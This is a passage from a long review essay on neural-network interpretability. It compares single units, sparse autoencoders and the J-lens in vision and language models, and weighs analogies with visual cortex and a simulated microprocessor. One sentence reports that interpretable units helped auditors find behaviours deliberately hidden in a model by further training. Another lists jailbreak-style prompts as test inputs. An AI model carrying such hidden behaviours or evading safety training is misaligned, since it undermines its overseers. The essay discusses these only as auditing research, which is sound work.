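Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what the essay calls recursive generalisation. A unit responds to one thing at first, and during training it begins responding to others, each closely related to something it already responds to. After several steps, two of the things it responds to may seem to have nothing in common. One unit in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

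Gao gives the example of a unit that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses might extend to other yellow things, to other round things and to dogs in flower fields, and from one of these they might extend further to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would be puzzled, even though each step between them was small.

This idea risks explaining anything, because with a little ingenuity people can find a chain of associations between almost any two objects. It is a real alternative to superposition only where the two make different predictions, which they do in at least three cases.

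- During training, an offshoot should appear after the step that leads to it. Cammarata followed some of the least legible units in the original design as they developed, and reports that they did spread into neighbouring territory.
- If superposition pairs unrelated things because they don't interfere, the pairings should be largely arbitrary and should differ when someone trains the network again. Offshoots should link related things each time.
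- A network with less room should pack in more unrelated things if superposition is right. If recursive generalisation is right, its units should just become broader.

Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them interpretable at every size. His results suggest that smaller networks have broader units. In a small version, one unit covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate units for particular cars.

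Gao describes a more extreme test in which the team cut layer 3b from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten units had clear descriptions. One of them covered curves and rings, and performed the function of ten of the original curve detectors.

The experiment with ten units is weaker evidence than it looks. Superposition needs room for a vast number of patterns that barely overlap, and a layer with ten units has much less room than one with hundreds. Superposition also works best for features that are rarely active, but even a single curve detector responds in about 11 per cent of cases. A supporter of superposition might therefore expect little of it in a tiny early layer. Comparing networks of different sizes is a better test because it includes deep layers with many units.

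Gao reports that the team also found that SAE features responded to a broader range of things than raw units did. This is hard to reconcile with the blind ratings of vision transformers, in which SAE features scored higher than raw units in every layer. Both results could be right, because the networks differ and a broad feature such as "round fruit" can be easier to recognise than a narrow one.

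### Reactions and independent evidence

The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis, and specialists have disagreed about its importance. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on *MIT Technology Review*, includes several sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

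Three follow-ups appeared in November 2026: *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). All three are about language models, and none retests the cat-and-car unit or the retrained InceptionV1.

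Older experiments on vision give the essay mixed support. Borowski and colleagues found a slight dip in interpretability at the highest layer of InceptionV1, which fits Cammarata's account of where units were hard to interpret. But InceptionV1 also came first in Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic scores, which is surprising if modern designs make units easier to interpret. This may be partly because a unit for V shapes would score badly despite its short description, since the foxes and car fronts that activate it don't look alike.

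### Where the middle is

The evidence on depth now comes from four quite different measurements.

| Source | What they judged | Where it was hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Raw units of InceptionV1, by whether people could predict them | Lowest and highest layers, by a small margin |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Raw units of 835 networks, by an automatic score | After the first fifth, with another drop in the last tenth |
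| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | SAE features and raw units of vision transformers, by people's ratings | The middle |
| Cammarata | Raw units of InceptionV1, by inspection with newer tools | The last layer before the labels |

Only the transformer study found the pattern that the argument for a stall predicts. The results could differ because of the networks, the methods or whether the studies examined units or features, and no two of the studies match on all three.

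Part of the problem is that counting layers is a poor way to locate the middle. In the transformer, once a Granny Smith feature has formed in layer 9, the residual stream carries it forward, so the last layers contain many finished features that correspond closely to labels. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each layer has to represent afresh everything that later layers need. If earlier layers have left too much processing unfinished, the last layer may hold a jumble of partly formed features. Its units would then respond to things that are still far from the labels, even though the layer is next to them in the diagram.

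A measure from the transformer study could help locate the middle by function. For each image, the researchers listed the 100 most important features in a layer's circuit. They then compared the lists for pairs of images, using the share of features in common minus the share expected by chance. Pairs with the same label shared more and more features towards the end of the network, while pairs with different labels still shared few. The functional middle would begin where features no longer depend on single patches, as the feature for L-shaped corners did, and end where images with the same label share most of their features. Applying this measure to InceptionV1 before and after Cammarata's changes would show whether its last layer had been functioning as a middle layer.

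## Units and features inside language models

In the studies of vision networks, researchers mostly described a unit by the images that activate it. In a language model, they can also describe a unit by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Partly because of this, several groups concluded in 2026 that single units are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Most of their figures cover a whole model, so they give only indirect evidence about the middle layers.

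### How a gated unit works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Like a vision transformer, it has a residual stream, with one list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to this stream twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of units called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The dispute is about the units in the MLP.

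Many current models use gated units. Each has two lists of input weights, g and u, and one output vector, w.

1. Multiply the residual stream, x, by g, number by number, and add up the products. Do the same with u. This gives two totals, g·x and u·x.
2. Pass the first total through a function that acts as a gate. A common choice is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.
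3. Multiply the gate's output by the second total to get the activation, a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x).
4. Add a·w to the residual stream.

The vector w is the same for every text, and only its multiplier, a, changes. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call such a unit a "context-gated steering vector". (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model's output one way.)

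Some invented totals show how the signs work.

| g·x | u·x | Activation | What the unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 11.8 times w |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | 11.8 times −w |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Almost nothing |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Almost nothing |

A unit can therefore act strongly in two opposite directions, w and −w, which generally make different words more likely. Researchers call these directions the unit's two poles and describe each separately.

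Shone and Dunlap give the example of unit 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The unit is active when the model has to name a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the unit makes the model more likely to write "John", though someone who looked only at the texts would probably call it polysemantic. The unit's gate is open only when the second total is negative, as in the second row of the table, so the vector that favours "John" is −w. An earlier automated description of when the unit activates doesn't mention John.

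So the two topics share a unit because they have the same answer. This explanation describes what the unit is used for, which people most often skipped when explaining units in visual cortex. It leaves out what activates the unit, which the older kind of description tried to supply. Someone who knew only that the unit adds "John" couldn't say whether it is also active in a sentence about John Lennon, or what in the residual stream opens its gate.

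### Why researchers turned away from units

In 2023, single units in language models seemed very hard to interpret. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the units of another. The explaining model described what activates a unit, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the unit's activity. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of units were interpretable. In the same year, a group at Anthropic rated the units of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

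Shone and Dunlap list three observations that led researchers away from units. A single unit was often active on several unrelated inputs. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate units in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, appeared to involve many units at once.

Superposition seemed to explain the first of these, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took this approach furthest with a related tool called a transcoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it can stand in for the block, whereas an SAE reconstructs a layer's activity.

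They used their transcoder to trace how an 18-layer model completes an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features for producing that word's first letter in the right place, and these led to a feature for writing "DAG". Every step can be described in plain language.

The drawback is that researchers then study a substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, their largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. They could correct the differences for one prompt at a time by adding error terms, but these terms have no interpretation.

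They also noticed that units were easier to interpret the more strongly they activated, and suggested that most of their method could run on plain units instead of transcoder features. Much of the 2026 work starts from these two points.

### Circuits built from single units

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Harder pairs put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it.

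Their measure, m, is how much more strongly the model favours the correct verb form than the incorrect one. They gave each unit a score for its effect on m:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the unit's activations for the original sentence and the partner sentence. If a unit's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and raising it by 1 raises m by 0.5, its score is 1. They calculated the last factor in a simplified copy of the model that holds the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that sentence. They then kept the units with the highest scores as the circuit and tested it on the original model.

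One test was faithfulness, the measure used for the vision transformer circuits, which asks how much of m survives when only the circuit is working. Arora and colleagues added completeness, which asks how much of m survives when everything except the circuit is working:

completeness = (m(without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every unit switched off, meaning that each unit's activation is replaced by its average. Suppose m is 6 for the whole model and 1 with every unit off. If the circuit alone scores 5.8, its faithfulness is 0.96. If the rest of the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.04. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Measuring completeness helps reveal whether the circuit leaves out a second route to the answer that would work just as well.

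A circuit of about 200 units scored close to perfect on both measures. The model has 458,752 units, and the researchers counted each one separately at every token, so they selected the circuit from a pool several times larger than that. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs largely because they used the outputs of an MLP block as the baseline. The block produces these outputs by adding up the vectors of thousands of units, so each output number mixes contributions from nearly all of them. Using the activations before that sum made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of calculating the scores closed the remaining gap. Some of the evidence that units are hopelessly mixed therefore came from measuring the block's outputs instead of the units themselves.

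The result shows that a few units control the choice between "is" and "are", but not what each of them does. In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Here the researchers identified small groups of units with particular roles, such as linking a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. That is closer to an understood mechanism. The step through the state happens inside the model, because the state's name need not appear in the question or the answer.

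### How many units have one main job

Cammarata's essay reports that in preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of unit poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Results were similar in other models with up to trillions of parameters.

According to the essay, the share of units with one job depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one, how deep in the network the units are, and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A unit for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period, and whether these are separate jobs is partly a matter of taste. The same unit also seemed to have an unrelated job until Cammarata noticed that the next word in those cases was often "boat". The analysis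 tool had used only the text before each activation, so it missed the connection to the next word, much as the automated description of unit 2760 missed "John".

The contrast between 1.7 and 90 per cent overstates the change since 2023, because the figures come from different models and measure different things. The older figure was based on whether a written description predicted a unit's activity, while in the audit Cammarata judged whether a pole's stronger activations made sense as one job. He also already believed the claim he was judging, and people who look hard for a theme may find one even in a network with random weights.

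Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small groups of units, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 units active in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual text, rose by 2.9 per cent. For example, if the loss started at 2.0, a typical value, this rise would lower the average probability the model gives to the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. Most of a unit's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description of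 only these extremes still covers most of that influence.

They then sorted each unit's strong activations into modes, based on which earlier units drove the unit and which later units used its output. Two texts on quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the unit plays the same part in both. Most units had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as one that responded to "Colorado" but had a rare second mode for "tornado".

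Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual units and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways.

- A judge model read a description and said whether the unit would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the unit's activation token by token in the range of strong activations. The researchers put these estimates in place of the real activations. They recovered 73 per cent of the damage that switching off the unit had caused, measured against the most that any such estimate could have recovered.
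- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the least informative of these. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, so a description as loose as "American place names" would score well, even though it would fail on a passage about Utah. The two-choice experiments on vision networks had the same weakness. The 73 per cent figure comes from a harder test, which requires predicting the right activation strength at the right word, but it still covers only strong activations.

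The third test goes from a description to an input, the reverse of the usual direction, as Lad and colleagues did with V4. Tigges and colleagues could run the actual model instead of a digital twin, so their test shows how much the better access helps.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what units contribute. If a unit's output vector combined pieces of unrelated features, as superposition implies, then a strongly active unit should often push the model towards two unrelated concepts together. In the cases they sampled, this happened about 1 per cent of the time or less. Their tool expresses output vectors as single tokens, so it could have missed a second contribution that has no one-word name. The true rate may therefore be higher, but it would have to be much higher to support the 2023 view that units combine unrelated features.

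### Larger models need more units for each word

In the strongest reply so far, inneratom-ai measured how many units a model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent limit. The test covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that they use all their units on every token.

| Family of dense models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Units needed per token | Increase |
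|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of units grew 36-fold, so the number of units needed still grew about 20-fold.

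inneratom-ai also questions how typical the Goodfire model is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that one untouched. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active units instead of 7.8. Ranking all the units together brings the requirement down to 12 per cent. And some of the tidiness may come from the router, since a unit that receives only certain tokens will look selective for them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering program made units look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

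Arora and colleagues need only 200 units because those units just decide between two forms of one verb, while the rest of the model does everything else. Gemma 3 needs up to 286,000 to preserve the whole prediction, including the grammar, the topic, the style and the chance that the next word isn't a verb. The method of choosing units also matters. inneratom-ai ranked them by activation strength, but a strongly activated unit can have little effect on the answer if its vector points in a direction that later layers don't use. Ranking units by their effect might well require fewer.

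The reply gives a reason to expect less from describing the units of a larger model, but it doesn't show that any single unit is harder to describe. With 286,000 units active on one token, a 90 per cent success rate in describing them would still leave nearly 29,000 without a single main function, and nobody could read the other 257,000 descriptions.

### From labelled units to complex behaviour

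Even a complete dictionary of units would not fully explain what a model does. Ameisen and colleagues automatically removed the least important features and links from their graphs, but a typical graph for one prompt still had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. They had to group the features by hand to make it readable. Their method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it traces the information that attention moves between tokens but doesn't explain why the model moved it. Labeling the MLP units doesn't explain this either.

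The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when a model recalls a fact. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many units before a model gets a fact wrong, but they found that these units generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts in the model are distributed but still interpretable. This addresses the long-standing concern that distributed computations can't be interpreted, though researchers still have to explain how many interpretable contributions combine to produce one answer.

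testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that a good theory should predict what happens in new situations, and that the results at Goodfire depend on which texts the researchers used. The essay proposes a simple standard: an explanation of the model's behaviour should tell us more than we would learn by reading the prompt. It lists texts on which to try this, including sequences with a made-up rule that the model must work out as it reads, strings of random words, odd tokens that are known to derail models, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

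This is another form of the old problem of designed stimuli, since a unit examined only on ordinary web text may seem to respond only to the *Titanic*. The made-up rules are probably the most informative test, because the model's behaviour then depends on how it combines information within the prompt, and the subject a unit usually responds to may reveal little about its role in that process.

Some evidence suggests that labels are useful even without a full account of behaviour. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap chose units by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through further training.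 Such an audit needs only a few informative units, so it can succeed while most of the model remains unexplained.

### Reading the residual stream layer by layer

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading the residual stream instead of single units. It provides the most detailed picture of depth in language models. Shone and Dunlap used the lens to read the output vectors of their units.

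An older tool, the logit lens, treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final layer's. The model uses a fixed matrix, W_U, to convert the final layer's stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies W_U to the intermediate stream instead, which produces a list of likely tokens. This works only if the intermediate layer stores concepts in the same directions as the final layer.

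In a hypothetical model, the residual stream has just two numbers. Layer 10 stores the concept "Texas" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), which the final table maps to "Texas". The same table might map (1, 0) to "spoon". A researcher using the logit lens on layer 10 would see "spoon" and conclude that the layer is unintelligible.

The J-lens first estimates how the later layers transform a signal. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

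J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This is a table of how much each number in the final residual stream, at token t′, changes when one nudges each number in layer ℓ at token t. They average over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over t′ from t onwards. The averaging removes what is peculiar to any one text and leaves the general tendency of a signal to make the model say a certain word, now or later. In the example, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The readout for a residual stream h is then

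lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and token.

The readouts change with depth in a way that doesn't fit a stall in the middle.

| Part of the model | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| Roughly the first third | Noise, mostly uninterpretable |
| A broad band of middle layers | Coherent words, often for abstract concepts |
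| The last few layers | The token that the model is about to produce |

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and its visible output was the count. In the middle layers, the lens showed words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer, such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". In other examples, the lens showed in the middle layers that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

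The noise in the first third probably arises because the lens measures what the model is disposed to output. The first layer's residual stream contains little beyond the identity of the current token, so a researcher can describe it by the input instead. This suggests one reason why middle layers used to look so difficult to interpret. Descriptions based on the input become less adequate further from the input, and the logit lens worked well only near the output, so neither method was adequate for the layers in between. The J-lens works in a good part of that range.

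The J-lens captures only a small part of what the middle layers hold. When the researchers tried to rebuild the vectors for various concepts from a few J-lens directions, they recovered a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance, as a commenter points out in *a global workspace in language models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. When that part was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The other 93 per cent or so presumably does something as well, but the lens doesn't capture it. In its basic form the lens also has directions only for single tokens, so a language model's equivalent of the vision transformer's vanishing-point feature might never show up.

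*J-space, open models*, an informal study by Elie, found a similar division into three parts. Elie measured how the J-lens directions for 4,096 common tokens relate to one another at each layer of a small Qwen model, then compared the layers. They fell into a block near the input, a long middle block and a short block near the output. In another test, the effect of a nudge on later tokens dropped abruptly 60 to 70 per cent of the way through all six models. Elie calls the write-up "vibe coded" because an AI model designed many of the experiments and ran them with little supervision, so the exact figures need independent checking.

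If the middle layers form one block with a shared way of representing things, units in different middle layers should be easy to compare. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving the outputs of units to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This removes much of the second objection from 2023. It also means that learning to read one middle layer helps a researcher read nearby layers, an advantage neuroscientists did not have when they moved from V2 to V4.

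### Whether the middle layers are still harder

In vision transformers, people rated middle-layer features as less interpretable even after SAEs had separated them. The new figures for units in language models are mostly averages over all layers, and Cammarata says the share with one job varies with depth, so the middle layers could be less interpretable than the averages suggest. If 80 per cent of poles in the middle third of layers had one main job and 95 per cent elsewhere did, the average would still be 90 per cent.

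The averages limit how much harder to interpret the middle layers could be. If Cammarata's audit drew equally on all layers, and every pole without a single main job was in the middle third, 30 per cent of the poles there would lack one. By the same reasoning, the audit would have failed to explain at most 12 per cent of the poles there. So if the audit is even roughly right, the better tools could still leave a dip as large as the one in the vision ratings, but not a stall.

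This applies to describing units one at a time, and even where descriptions exist, they may be less exact in the middle layers. Unit 2760 is in layer 28 of 32, so its vector passes through only a few more layers before the model outputs a word, and "adds John" is close to a full account of its effect. A vector from layer 14 passes through 17 more layers of attention and units, any of which may use it differently depending on the text. The J-lens averages those uses. If a unit's effect varies a great deal between texts, the average could be a readable word that describes few of the individual cases.

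## How far the comparison between cortex and artificial networks holds

The more closely artificial networks resemble visual cortex, the more reason the history of V2 and V4 gives to expect that work on their middle layers will stall. People in both fields have argued about how close the resemblance is.

### Arguments from neuroscience's record

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come closest to the argument for a stall. In their account, neuroscientists first offered cells selective for a bar or a face as explanations of how the brain represents objects. They later studied patterns of activity across many cells, and then how those patterns change over time. People studying vision networks repeated much of this sequence. They found units that seemed to detect objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its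 importance for the task. Hu and colleagues present this history as a warning about careless inference and don't forecast failure. They think neuroscientists made progress by splitting vague questions, such as how the brain recognises objects, into more exact ones.

*Trading places*, a more pessimistic essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, predicts that machine learning researchers who want explanations will meet the same problems as neuroscientists, because complex systems are hard to understand with the tools both fields use. According to The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay, who works in psychology and data science, told a workshop that neuroscience "is not delivering" and proposed merging the fields.

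None of these writers argues from V2 and V4 to the intermediate layers of artificial networks. The six-step argument for a stall is a reconstruction from claims that people have made separately.

### The pessimists' case

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability for reasons that don't rely on visual cortex. They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak nonlinear connections. They think researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule.

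They also make an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or about a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The description will therefore leave things out, mostly unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

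A model's size is a poor guide to the complexity of its parts, though. Cowley and colleagues' large model of V4 had about 5,000 times as many parameters as a smaller model that described one cell nearly as well. People also don't have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once, since engineers understand chips one module at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because studies of vision have found the kind of loss they describe. People who had seen the strongest images for a vision unit did badly on images that activated it less strongly, and a V4 cell's best and worst images accounted for only about a quarter of its predicted responses.

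They also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another collection of text, the sentences that activated it most strongly were of a different kind. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind cut back its work on them.

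This was the record in May 2025, before the results on single units in language models. Those results answer some of the complaints, but not the one about usefulness, because the units Shone and Dunlap chose by description also usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still notes that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that explanations are often incomplete and methods scale poorly, but regards these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

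Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many units and then strengthen or suppress them, for instance to make a model more honest. Their argument is not specific to the middle layers. If complexity and size are the obstacles, interpretation should be difficult almost everywhere in a large model.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest trying to understand the code that defines a network and how it learns, rather than the trained network. They think the code is far easier to understand, because fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. But the same code could train one network on kitchenware and another on X-rays, so the code alone doesn't show what a particular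 unit responds to.

### What complete access removes

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, who also led the work on *Zoom In*, is the best-known list of reasons for optimism. It gives six advantages of studying artificial networks. These advantages help more with some of the five possible causes of the difficulty in interpreting V2 and V4 than with others. The five were scarce data, badly chosen stimuli, a lack of words for the features, features that share a cell, and context.

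- **Every unit, any number of stimuli.** Researchers can record all of a network's units on millions of images, without noise, and return to the same units the next day. This removes the shortage of data about as completely as anything could.
- **Known weights.** A full map of the connections between cells would still not give their strengths, or even show which ones excite and which inhibit. In a network all of this is on file. It helps most with shared units, because a researcher can check what later units do with a signal. Cammarata's case against superposition in the "dog" units depended on such a check.
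- **Fewer distinct units.** A convolutional network repeats the same weights across the image. Olah compares roughly 150 million cells in human V1 with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough to study one by one. The advantage is smaller in language models, which can have hundreds of thousands of units.
- **Optimised images.** These reduce the risk of choosing the wrong stimuli. Olah argues that whatever appears in such an image is there because it made the unit respond more, with a caveat about the penalties that keep images natural. Geirhos and colleagues later found that the images can drive a unit by an unusual route.
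- **Exact interventions.** Researchers can switch off any unit or edit any weight. This tests whether a unit matters, and it can expose a description that fits only by coincidence.
- **One shared network.** A neuroscientist loses a cell when the electrode comes out or the animal dies. Anyone can load InceptionV1 and look at unit 447 in layer 4c, which Olah and his collaborators all know as a car detector. Because of this, Cammarata could return to the cat-and-car unit years later and propose a new account of it. Nobody can do the same for a V4 cell recorded in 2001.

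None of the six provides the missing words. Even with full access to the networks, the people who rated vision transformers still needed effort to work out the more abstract features.

The comparison holds only partly for context. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling response to something they couldn't record, such as input from another area or a change in the animal's state. Researchers studying an artificial network can't use this explanation, because they have a record of the whole context. But a unit's response still depends on that context, so a description of the unit has to take it into account. Lindsay expects that work on networks will show neuroscientists that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck".

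### Pope's argument from brain stimulation

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), Quintin Pope describes neuroscience as if it were research on AI. He imagines that an alien gives researchers a collection of AI agents, each trained on different data that nobody can now obtain. The researchers can't pause the agents, copy them or run them twice on the same input. They can insert at most ten electrodes into each agent, all much larger than the circuits they touch, and they have only 1960s technology. Neuroscientists working under similar limits found places in the brain where stimulation was rewarding, though few people would expect the researchers in Pope's example to find the places that carry the agents' reward signal. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current was rewarding and changed the animals' behaviour, and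 Robert Heath reported similar results in people ten years later.

Pope suggests that brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size. Their connections are sparser, which may favour giving each concept its own cell, and long or widespread activity uses energy. Pope also blames dropout, which switches off units at random during training. If 10 per cent of units are switched off, a concept stored in one unit is lost on one input in ten, but a concept copied across three units is lost on only one in a thousand, so training favours spreading concepts out. Since evolution did not select for interpretability, Pope thinks that engineers who aim for it should be able to do better.

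The examples from the brain show less than this about V4. Pope counts a system as more interpretable if people can change its behaviour predictably, and stimulating a reward area can do that even if nobody knows what the area's cells compute. Pope's proposal about engineering has more support. Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1, which has a legible last layer, is an example of what Pope had in mind. Pope also expected larger networks to be easier to interpret, but people found them no easier in Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of vision models.

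### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete access to a system is enough to understand it. They accurately simulated each of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The behaviours they studied were the start of three early video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire, so Jonas and Kording had most of the advantages on Olah's list.

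They also knew what a good explanation of the processor would include. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

To imitate lesion studies, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Transistors do simple jobs, such as taking part in an addition, and which games fail depends on which ones need that job. A researcher who didn't know how processors work might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong* because removing it stopped only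 that game.

Jonas and Kording then plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the processor had just displayed. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak like a V1 cell's curve for orientation. None of the five example transistors they showed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

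A search for patterns across all the transistors did somewhat better, finding the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another method, which looks for parts whose past activity helps predict that of other parts, found some real influences and missed others. These findings were correct, but even with unlimited data, no method revealed the chip's hierarchy of registers, adders and gates.

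The AlexNet unit that seemed to prefer sharp points shows that the same error can occur in a trained network. Jonas and Kording point out that the lesion results would have meant more if the processor had performed a single operation over and over. Arora and colleagues did something close to this when they compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

### Why a trained network is not a chip

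A processor may be a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Jonas and Kording anticipated this objection and list many differences between processors and brains, including the far larger number of inputs to a typical neuron, but they see little reason to think that the methods would work better on brains.

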